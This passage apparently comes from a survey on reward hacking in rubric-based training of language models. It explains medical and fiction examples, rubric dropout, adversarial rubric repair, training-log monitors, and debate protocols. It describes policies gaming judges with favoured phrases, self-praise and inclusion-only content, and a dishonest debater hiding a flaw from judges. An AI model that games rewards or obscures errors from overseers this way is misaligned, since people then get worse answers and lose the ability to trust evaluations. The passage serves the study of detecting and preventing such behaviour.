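| Bias | Step at which hacking began, instructions | Step at which hacking began, health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | None seen | 68 |
| Set format | 301 | None seen |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

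The researchers found that hacking began earliest when the favoured feature already tended to appear in successful responses, because training for quality then reinforced the feature too. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, so hacking began later, but self-praise then spread quickly. On health questions, training with an unaltered judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

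Six runs with one small model are limited evidence for this pattern, but the pattern suggests a useful check. Before training on fiction, a developer could look for features, such as elaborate description, that are common in the policy's better stories and that the judge may overvalue. The policy may learn to exploit the judge's preference for those features first.

### When the response meets the criteria and is worse

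The stronger judge only partly solved the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. They compared the medical policy trained with that judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that checked that claims were true or that something was absent carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the truth and absence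 criteria fell slightly.

It is easier to list what a good answer or story should contain than every way it could go wrong. A rubric might reward a vivid setting, a secret and a change of heart, and a policy could earn all three rewards by putting these elements into every scene. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they did not change the balance of the criteria and retrain.

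*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changed how the criteria combine but not their wording. After training on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, a four-billion-parameter policy scored 32.1 on detailed HealthBench criteria, up from 26.6. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria from practising doctors, which ask whether the response gets the main decision right for this patient. When told "My baby has a fever," the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

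A test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases showed why this could happen. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore get more reward by naming relevant items than by making the right decision.

The researchers then grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference, so length alone was not the cause. The full method, ProRubric, also adds to each group a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and the score on the detailed criteria to 35.0.

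### Results from writing

Training on writing rubrics had a better outcome. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two LLM judges compared responses from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
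| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges agreed that the policy had become worse at medicine and better at writing. Its score on the Creative-v3 benchmark rose from 27.9 to 35.0 with a weighted sum, and to 37.7 with ProRubric. The two domains may differ because one wrong decision can make a medical answer fail, while a story seldom depends on a single rubric item.

No people took part in these comparisons. Neither judge could have noticed a habit like "galactic", because each saw only two responses to one prompt at a time. The benefit was also smaller for a larger model. Rubric training raised an eight-billion-parameter policy from 36.0 to 38.9 on Creative-v3, while learning from example responses raised it to 43.8.

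In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to write stories of up to 4,000 words. An LLM judge scored qualities such as character, pacing and atmosphere. When the researchers optimised models for the positive qualities, the prose became systematically overwrought, so they added a penalty for overwrought prose. Shorter stories then received inflated scores because they had fewer sentences to penalise, so the researchers multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15. A story a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward.

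The final rubric contains ten kinds of penalty, worth up to 151 points, and six positive qualities, worth up to 100. In the medical rubrics, by contrast, almost all the weight rewarded inclusion. In a blinded evaluation, people clearly preferred the trained model's stories to those of the model it started from, and often praised their atmosphere and voice. This is the best evidence here that a policy can train on separately scored literary qualities and produce stories people like more. However, the improvement can't be attributed to the rubric alone, because training also included human-written stories as high-scoring examples.

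Exploiting a reward in another field can also harm a model's writing. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a policy on health questions with the self-praise bonus, and its WritingBench score fell from 4.5 to 3.3. Training with the unaltered judge lowered the score only to 4.1.

### Removing random criteria during training

A policy can learn a cheap way to satisfy a criterion more easily if the criterion earns a reward at every step. In August 2026, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, proposed leaving out a random part of each rubric during training. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 when the response meets it, and $m_k$ is 1 when the criterion stays in, the reward is

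$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

All the responses to one prompt are scored on the same selection of criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The selection changes at the next step, but at least three criteria always remain.

Suppose two stories each beat their group's average by three points. One gains all three points from a single criterion, and the other gains one point from each of three criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both stories lead by 1.5 points on average, before GRPO rescales the scores. The first story's lead is either 3 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The second's has a standard deviation of 0.87, so training reinforces that story more steadily. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

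They trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to prompts from a separate benchmark. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy in medicine, averaged over steps 400 to 600, and the share of criteria that only GPT-4o-mini accepted.

| Share of criteria removed | Stronger judge's score | Wrongly credited |
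|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| About 20% | 28.7 | 39.5% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| About 40% | 28.5 | 38.5% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| About 60% | 27.7 | 37.8% |

The researchers recommend removing 30% to 50% of the criteria. At 60%, the remaining criteria may no longer cover enough of what matters. In science, the largest policy's score rose from 50.4 without dropout to 56.8 at 30% and 57.4 at 50%. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did worse in medicine than leaving the rubric unchanged.

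Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 with half the criteria removed. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8. A developer who kept the best checkpoint from the ordinary run would therefore have a much better policy than one who used dropout and trained too long. Dropout looks most useful for developers who lack a reliable way to decide when to stop.

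Removing a single criterion has little effect if another covers nearly the same requirement. If two criteria repeat a requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises the requirement's chance of disappearing to 50%. In a rubric for the lighthouse novel, "chapter 17 follows from earlier events" and "earlier chapters prepare for the revelation" would probably belong in the same group.

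Block Dropout raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout at the same rate in all six combinations of field and model size. However, the researchers ran most versions only once. They ran each version of the four-billion-parameter medical policy twice. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and then 23.1, while Block Dropout scored 25.1 and then 25.9. The reported gain of 2.8 points comes from the later runs only, and in the earlier runs Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower. Since two runs of the same method can differ by three points, the smaller gains in medicine are uncertain for both methods.

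Neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If a judge overrates every quality of a story that contains "silver light", removing half the criteria leaves that bias in the remaining half.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that looks for weaknesses in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. A language model writes a response that should meet every criterion despite a serious defect. A judge checks that the response earns full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and makes the response much worse. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without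 an accepted revision.

The dull story about the keeper's sister and her two letters, which met the checkable criteria for an engaging story, could be such an attack. One repair might be to add the criterion "the keeper chooses to give up something he values". The attacker would then look for a dull story that also meets this criterion.

The researchers tested the rubrics by having a judge use them to choose between two responses. The judge's accuracy averaged 77.1% across nine sets of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 72.1% for a version of Recursive Rubric Decomposition with equal weights. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a response, so concrete bad examples seem to matter. On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better wording.

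The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 ordinary chat requests. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics, although some margins were small. They call this indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, because they did not track exploitation during training. None of the nine test sets covers fiction specifically, and the method depends on a model that can recognise a serious defect. LLM judges have been unreliable on single stories, so a person should probably confirm the defects in fiction.

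### Warning signs during training

The clearest sign of exploitation is a training score that keeps rising while a stronger judge's score levels off or falls. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run without dropout, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from 31.2%, while the training judge's score on the same benchmark climbed to 72%. A consistently harsher judge would give lower scores throughout, but that alone would not make them start falling. The stronger judge's errors may also change as the policy's style changes, so human readers should still check a sample of responses. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for scoring every response in training.

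A component whose scores approach the maximum is also worth checking. Once every story in a group gets full marks for description, that component no longer affects which story training reinforces. The policy may have learned to describe things well or found a shortcut, and the high score alone doesn't show which. For example, the medical policies trained with and without dropout both earned about 98% of the available training reward, but the stronger judge rated them differently.

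Responses may also become more alike. Late in the science run without dropout, every response reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. For stories, a developer could measure the share that contain each word at every checkpoint and look for sudden increases, a check that would have caught "galactic".

Mahmoud and colleagues found another sign of exploitation that can be measured without a second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In the runs with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, although the training score kept rising.

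A language model can also check the training logs for hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses without access to the hidden bonus. Across six runs, its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a response can look normal by itself even when the trend across steps is obvious.

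### Reading five checkpoints

The figures in this table are invented. A policy trains on the average of four component scores, each out of 10, while the developer tests saved checkpoints with a stronger judge and human readers.

| Invented example | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot coherence | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Dialogue | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
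| Description | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Ending | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| **Reward (average)** | **5.1** | **6.0** | **6.8** | **7.0** | **7.1** |
| Stronger judge, average | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Stronger judge, description | 5.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Readers who prefer it to step 0 | n/a | 62% | 68% | 60% | 49% |
| Stories with "silver light" | 1% | 3% | 14% | 47% | 81% |

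Up to step 200, all four component scores rise, and both the stronger judge and readers rate the stories as better. The policy has probably improved, though its growing use of "silver light" is already worth checking.

Between steps 200 and 400, the reward rises by another 0.3 points. Description accounts for all of this increase, because its gain of 1.3 adds 0.325 to the average and the slightly worse endings subtract 0.025. Over the same period, the stronger judge's score for description falls by 1.7 points. A developer who looked only at the reward would keep the last checkpoint, even though readers like its stories no better than those from before training.

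The judges' disagreement suggests that the training judge is scoring the criterion incorrectly. To test this, the developer can add "silver light" to some step 0 stories and remove it from some step 400 stories. If adding the phrase raises the description scores and removing it lowers them, the developer should correct the judge and resume training from step 200.

If the stronger judge had also given description 9.9 at step 400 while readers lost interest, the problem would more likely be the criterion. The stories might be extremely vivid but tiring to read. The developer could then lower the weight on description, or add a penalty for overwrought prose as Rajendhran and colleagues did, and ask readers to compare the new stories with those from step 200.

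## Whether checked parts show that the whole is aligned

Suppose a developer has tested every component of a reward for novels, repaired the ones that failed, and found no sign of exploitation in the latest checkpoint. The developer would like to conclude that the whole reward is aligned, meaning that a policy trained to maximise it will write the novels people want. Leike and colleagues gave the strongest argument for this kind of conclusion in their proposal for recursive reward modelling.

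### Alignment by induction

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for every whole number from 1 up by proving it for 1, then proving that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. In the recursive scheme, the statement is "agent $k$ is aligned". People can judge the first agent's work unaided, so ordinary reward modelling should align it. An aligned agent then gives people honest and competent help in judging the next agent, so their feedback aligns that one too. If this works at every level, an agent that writes novels will be aligned even if nobody has time to read them.

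Leike and colleagues attach two conditions: reward modelling has to produce aligned agents, and errors must not build up from one level to the next. They call whether the second condition holds an important open question.

The condition on errors matters because real agents are only approximately aligned. In a simple model, each level adds a new error $\varepsilon$ and passes on the error it inherited, multiplied by $m$:

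$$e_k = m\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $m$ is 0.5, the error never reaches 2, however many levels there are. If $m$ is 1.5, the error reaches 113 by the tenth level. Leike and colleagues suggest ways to dampen mistakes, such as using several agents together or training agents to look for errors. In the book summaries by Wu and colleagues, mistakes near the bottom of the tree carried upwards, which gives some reason for concern. But their tree has too few levels to show whether $m$ is above or below 1.

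A reward made of separate components must meet similar conditions. The components must cover everything readers value, each must measure the quality it is named for, and the rule for combining them must be right. Their combined error must also stay small. These conditions must still hold for the texts the policy writes after training. Leike and colleagues warn that even a correct reward may not produce the intended policy, because training can stall or explore too little.

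### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that maximises a reward based on only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. Limited resources force trade-offs among these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, which would increase its reward.

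For example, a writer might divide three units of effort among coherence ($a$), description ($b$) and humour ($c$), so that $a + b + c = 3$. Readers value the novel at $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of a quality adds less than the last, and that having almost none of any one quality ruins the book. The reward includes only $\ln a + \ln b$. The policy in the table starts with too many jokes.

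| Coherence and description, each | Humour | Reward | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 1.495 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

Training on the incomplete reward improves the novel at first. Once the three qualities are equal, further training raises the reward from 0 to 0.80 while the value to readers falls from 0 to −3.80. Cutting humour again, to 0.0001, would add less than 0.01 to the reward and lower the value by another 4.6.

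This collapse depends on two conditions in the theorem. First, pushing the attributes too far in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which is likely when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If something kept humour from dropping below 0.5, the novel would lose only 0.25. A language model trained on human fiction may still produce some humour even if the reward ignores it. The trade-off may also be weaker in writing than in the example, because one good sentence can be coherent, vivid and funny.

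Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the collapse. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Another is to let people change the reward during training. The researchers prove that small improvements in the reward also improve the true value if the reward counts the attributes people would currently gain most from increasing, and if the agent wastes no resources.

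At the start of training in the example, a little more coherence or description is worth four times as much as the same amount of humour, so a reward for coherence and description is the right one. Once all three qualities are equal, that reward is no longer right, and the developer should stop training or change it. A list of components that is good enough at first may therefore need replacing later, even if every component still measures its quality correctly.

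### Does every finite rubric lead to reward hacking?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue more broadly that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation omits, whatever its training method. Their model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

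A policy in this model divides limited effort among several qualities. Quality $i$ has a true weight $w_i$ and, if the evaluation measures it, a reward weight $r_i$. The policy behaves as if the weights were

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the policy follows the evaluation instead of what people really want. Wang and Huang prove that each omitted quality gets no more effort than it would ideally get, and that the overall result falls short of the ideal.

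Most of the paper's assumptions are mild: work has more than one quality, effort is limited, and training affects behaviour. Another is that the evaluation measures fewer qualities than people care about, which seems safe for fiction. But the conclusion is weaker than the title suggests, because it compares the trained policy only with the best possible one, not with the policy before training, and doesn't limit how large the difference could be.

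In one example that meets their conditions, three equally important qualities share three units of effort, and the amount of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only the first two qualities, with the correct weights.

| Policy | Effort on each measured quality | Effort on the omitted quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 2 | 2.83 |
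| After training, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.89 |
| After training, $\lambda$ close to 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the policy neglects the omitted quality, as the theorem predicts, but still does better than before training. In the worst case it falls only 18% short of the ideal, whereas the loss in the logarithmic example has no limit. A developer therefore needs to know how much readers mind when a quality is missing, which the theorem does not establish.

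Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", $\tilde w_i/w_i$, which developers could calculate before they deploy the agent. They claim that a measured quality gets too little effort if its index is below 1, but this is wrong in some cases. In the example with $\lambda$ at 0.5, if the evaluation gave both measured qualities a weight of 0.9, each would have an index of 0.95 but get 1.32 units of effort, more than the ideal of 1. The agent would take the extra effort from the omitted quality. The index still ranks the qualities correctly when they all matter equally and need the same effort.

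Their argument against a single overall judgement also has a gap, because a single number can depend on every quality. They say that one number covers only one dimension of quality, so a holistic score must leave out nearly everything, but their proof concerns qualities that earn no reward. In the example, if a judge's score equalled the true value, a policy that maximised the score would divide its effort equally. This supports keeping an open judgement of the whole story alongside the rubric.

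### Qualities that exist only in the whole

Even a complete set of accurate scores can give the wrong result if the rule for combining them is too simple. Suppose the narrator of the lighthouse novel describes the keeper either warmly or coldly, and the keeper behaves either well or badly.

| | The keeper behaves well | The keeper behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Warm narrator | Sincere | Ironic |
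| Cold narrator | Ironic | Sincere |

If a user asks for an ironic novel, both ironic versions should score higher than both sincere ones. No weighted sum of warmth and good behaviour can produce this ranking, because if warmth is worth $t$ points and good behaviour is worth $u$, the scores of the two ironic versions add up to $t + u$, and so do the scores of the two sincere versions.

Taking the lowest component score as the total doesn't work either. Warmth should lower the total when the keeper behaves well and raise it when he behaves badly, but raising one component can never lower the minimum. Weights that depend on the prompt also fail, because all four versions answer the same prompt and so get the same weights.

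The developer could add irony as a separate component. Its judge would have to compare the narrator's tone with what happens in the story, so this component can't be checked by looking at either one alone. Judging the theme of the lamp, which the keeper lights a little later each night, requires reading all twenty chapters. In both cases, decomposition names the quality but doesn't divide most of the work of judging it into smaller parts.

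The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Wang and Huang similarly assume that, for AI agents that use tools, a fixed share of all pairs of tools creates new ways for work to be good or bad. Under this assumption, the share of qualities an evaluation covers approaches zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

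It is uncertain whether qualities in fiction multiply in this way. Most pairs may interact too little to matter, so an evaluation could miss many of these interactions and still capture most of what readers value. But a single important interaction, such as irony, is enough to make the total misleading even when every score in it is correct.

### Many small chances of error

The scores themselves will sometimes be wrong. Suppose assistants make six checks on each of the novel's twenty chapters, and each of the 120 checks has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all are right is

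$$0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$$

On average, 1.2 of the 120 checks will be wrong. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge agreed with the panel on medical criteria 92.1% of the time. If the checks were only that reliable, all 120 would be right for only about one novel in 20,000.

The effect of one wrong check depends on how the checks are combined. If the reward is the average of 120 scores, a single mistake hardly changes it. But if a novel passes only when no chapter has a serious fault, missing one such fault can make the verdict wrong.

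The assumption that errors are independent is too optimistic for a policy in training, mainly because training selects for mistakes that raise the reward. Errors that occur together are a smaller problem. If one judge makes all the checks, its mistakes may cluster in a few novels, which would leave more novels without mistakes than independent errors would.

Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of ordinary bad chapters. If the policy writes 100 different bad chapters, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Training then reinforces chapters like the one that passed, and the check may catch far fewer than 99% of those.

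### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When there are too many checks for people to repeat, they may have to rely on AI systems to find the ones that matter. One way to do this is debate, in which two systems defend opposing answers, break their arguments into smaller claims, and narrow the dispute to a claim that a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the method with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

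Their simplest illustration is a number hundreds of digits long, the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into many ranges, and says that each range contains no actual factor. Almost all of these claims about ranges are true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't tell which, so a judge who examines a few ranges will probably find nothing wrong.

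Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. They were more concerned about the physics debates, where the two could look alike. Honest arguments were also long and could fail because of a single error. One already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. To decide the smallest claims correctly, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they think is probably unreasonable.

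Researchers studying debate had already solved a related problem, in which a debater made only true claims that together gave a false impression. They let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the conclusion. This doesn't help when the conclusion would follow if every claim were true, but one claim is false and nobody can find it.

A similar problem could arise with a novel. Suppose an assistant supports the verdict "the plot holds together" with 500 claims about individual scenes, and one false claim conceals a contradiction that ruins the book. A person who checks 20 claims at random has a 4% chance of finding the false one. Someone who reads the whole novel may feel that the plot fails without being able to explain why. Their reaction is useful evidence, like the fast test's result for the number, and a developer should not ignore it just because every criterion has passed.

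Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough that they could find a single flaw in it, or if it would remain correct unless it had many flaws. A long argument that one mistake could overturn meets neither condition.

### Making the other side estimate the risk

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed new rules that don't require the honest side to find the flaw. A prover splits its argument into claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that claim until a person can judge the last step. The prover gains by correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors.

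In the example of the large number, the prover might claim that each of ten ranges contains no factor. If exactly one claim is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, but the estimate is then wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten more, the error shrinks to about one point, so a dishonest prover gains little from a flaw it can't find.

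These rules make it harder for an honest prover to win, because the estimator can express a small doubt about many claims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that if each claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing. A smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument.

Suppose a contradiction in any one of twenty chapters would ruin the mystery of who wrote the letter. Then $\rho$ is 20, and a 1% doubt about each chapter can add up to a 20% doubt about the mystery. Now suppose the theme of the lamp would fail only if readers missed at least ten of its twenty mentions. Then $\rho$ is 2, and a 1% doubt about each mention adds up to at most a 2% doubt about the theme.

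The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when an honest prover has no others. This is sensible when accepting a false claim would be dangerous. But if the protocol were part of a reward for fiction, it could discourage a policy from writing tightly plotted mysteries, because the argument that such a plot works may depend on every chapter.

The protection against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, but it has other limits. The estimator's computation can grow in proportion to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each round. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion, so each round can contain only a few claims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions.

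The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. The larger difficulty for fiction may be the last step, where the theory relies on human judgement to give a correct answer, because two readers can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either being wrong.

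### When 10% of the reward is unexplained

Components found inside an existing reward model usually leave part of its score, the residual, unexplained. If the named components explain 90% of the variation in scores, whether it is safe to ignore the other 10% depends on how the residual is distributed.

Suppose the named components measure a story's true quality perfectly. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.9, and the reward is this quality plus an unrelated residual with a variance of 0.1. In one version, the residual is also normal. In the other, it adds ten points to one story in a thousand, perhaps because of an odd phrase, and nothing to the rest. The table gives the average true quality of the stories with the highest rewards.

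| Stories selected by reward | Quality with a normal residual | Quality with a rare ten-point bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Top 2% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

With mild selection, the two residuals are almost equally harmless. With strong selection, quality still rises with the normal residual, but with the other, nearly all the selected stories are ordinary ones that happened to receive the bonus. The share of variation explained is practically the same for both residuals, so a developer can't use it to tell them apart. During training, a policy can move quickly from the conditions in the first row to those in the last.

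*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version of this result for training with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from that of the original model. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in distributions such as the normal, some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the original model. If error and usefulness are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets usefulness rise without limit.

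The theorem about heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The reassuring theorem assumes that a reward model's error is independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false of real reward models. If a reward model overrates elaborate description, for example, its error will be largest in stories with a lot of it, and the description may also make those stories better or worse than average.

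They also tested two reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, as did the other's scores for random sequences of tokens. This suggests that the errors are also light-tailed, but it is weak evidence about texts that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. Their search for high-scoring texts found only modest rewards for very unlikely sequences.

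Capping the reward prevents the extreme case, and rubric scores between 0 and 1 are already capped. But stories that exploit an error in the scoring can still reach the same maximum as good stories. A developer should therefore check the highest-scoring stories separately, even when the components explain most of the overall variation in scores.

### How far an audit carries over to new texts

A check made on one collection of stories can support a claim about another if the two are similar enough. Suppose the policy never makes any story more than $M$ times as likely as it was in the audit. Then the average size of the reward's error on the policy's stories can be at most $M$ times the average in the audit:

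$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\text{error}] \;\le\; M\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\text{error}]$$

In the invented example of "silver light", the judge added 0.5 to the score of each story that contained the phrase. The average error was 0.005 when 1% of stories contained it and 0.405, or 81 times as large, when 81% did.

Developers can rarely calculate $M$ for long texts. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't supply $M$ either, because the penalty limits an average over the policy's outputs and can let a few of them become far more likely. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting new human feedback during training, citing early experiments in which agents learned to exploit reward models that had stopped receiving it. New feedback gives people a chance to correct errors in the texts the policy is now writing, but they have to repeat the work as the policy changes.

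### What formal results can guarantee

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is completely safe to optimise a substitute for the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving a policy on one can never make it worse on the other.

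Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the reward counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this reward is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no increase in its reward can leave the owner with fewer clean rooms.

A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because a robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. This fits the other models of omitted qualities, where the damage depends on how much the missing parts matter compared with the measured ones.

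The first reward also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns 0.5 on average. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0. The attic robot earns more, even though it gives the owner half a clean room on average and the kitchen robot gives a whole one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their abstract states that two rewards can be unhackable over all random policies only if one of them is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with an important exception for equivalent rewards, which rank every policy in the same order. The theorem requires the set of policies to include all small variations on at least one policy. A real language model can't represent every such variation, so the theorem may not strictly apply to it. But the cleaning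 example requires only random choices with probabilities that training can adjust, and language models choose words this way.

For a finite set of policies, unhackable rewards that are neither constant nor equivalent usually exist. The 2026 paper also corrects the conditions for this result. A developer's own reward may not be one of them, but the developer can sometimes find out. With five checkpoints, for example, readers could compare stories from each of the ten pairs to see whether they ever prefer the checkpoint with the lower reward. Agreement in all ten would support the reward's ranking of those checkpoints, but not of later ones.

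*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses a small set of policies, with a proof that a repaired reward is not hackable relative to just two: a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. If the second policy earns more of the repaired reward than the reference policy, it is no worse by the true reward. This guarantee is much weaker than one for all policies, but it may be enough for a developer deciding whether to replace an old model.

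Under this strict definition of hackability, a single reversal between two policies makes a reward hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this strictness weakens the practical lesson, but they still suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training a policy instead of as complete specifications of what it should maximise.

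In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) tried to test an agent's values directly. They wanted something like a driving test that people could give to any agent, with as few questions as possible. They studied exact tests for rational agents and approximate ones in simple grid worlds and simulated driving. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many test environments.

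A short test can support conclusions about untested stories only under strong assumptions about the agent. Suppose a developer knew that a policy always chose the story with the highest weighted sum of coherence and originality. Its choices on a few well-chosen pairs of stories would then narrow down the two weights, and the result would apply to every other story. But this assumes that the policy has no other preferences, which is one of the things the developer wanted to verify. Language models also don't choose consistently enough to be rational agents of this kind, and readers can't write down the exact values that the test should look for.

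### Finding faults without certifying the whole

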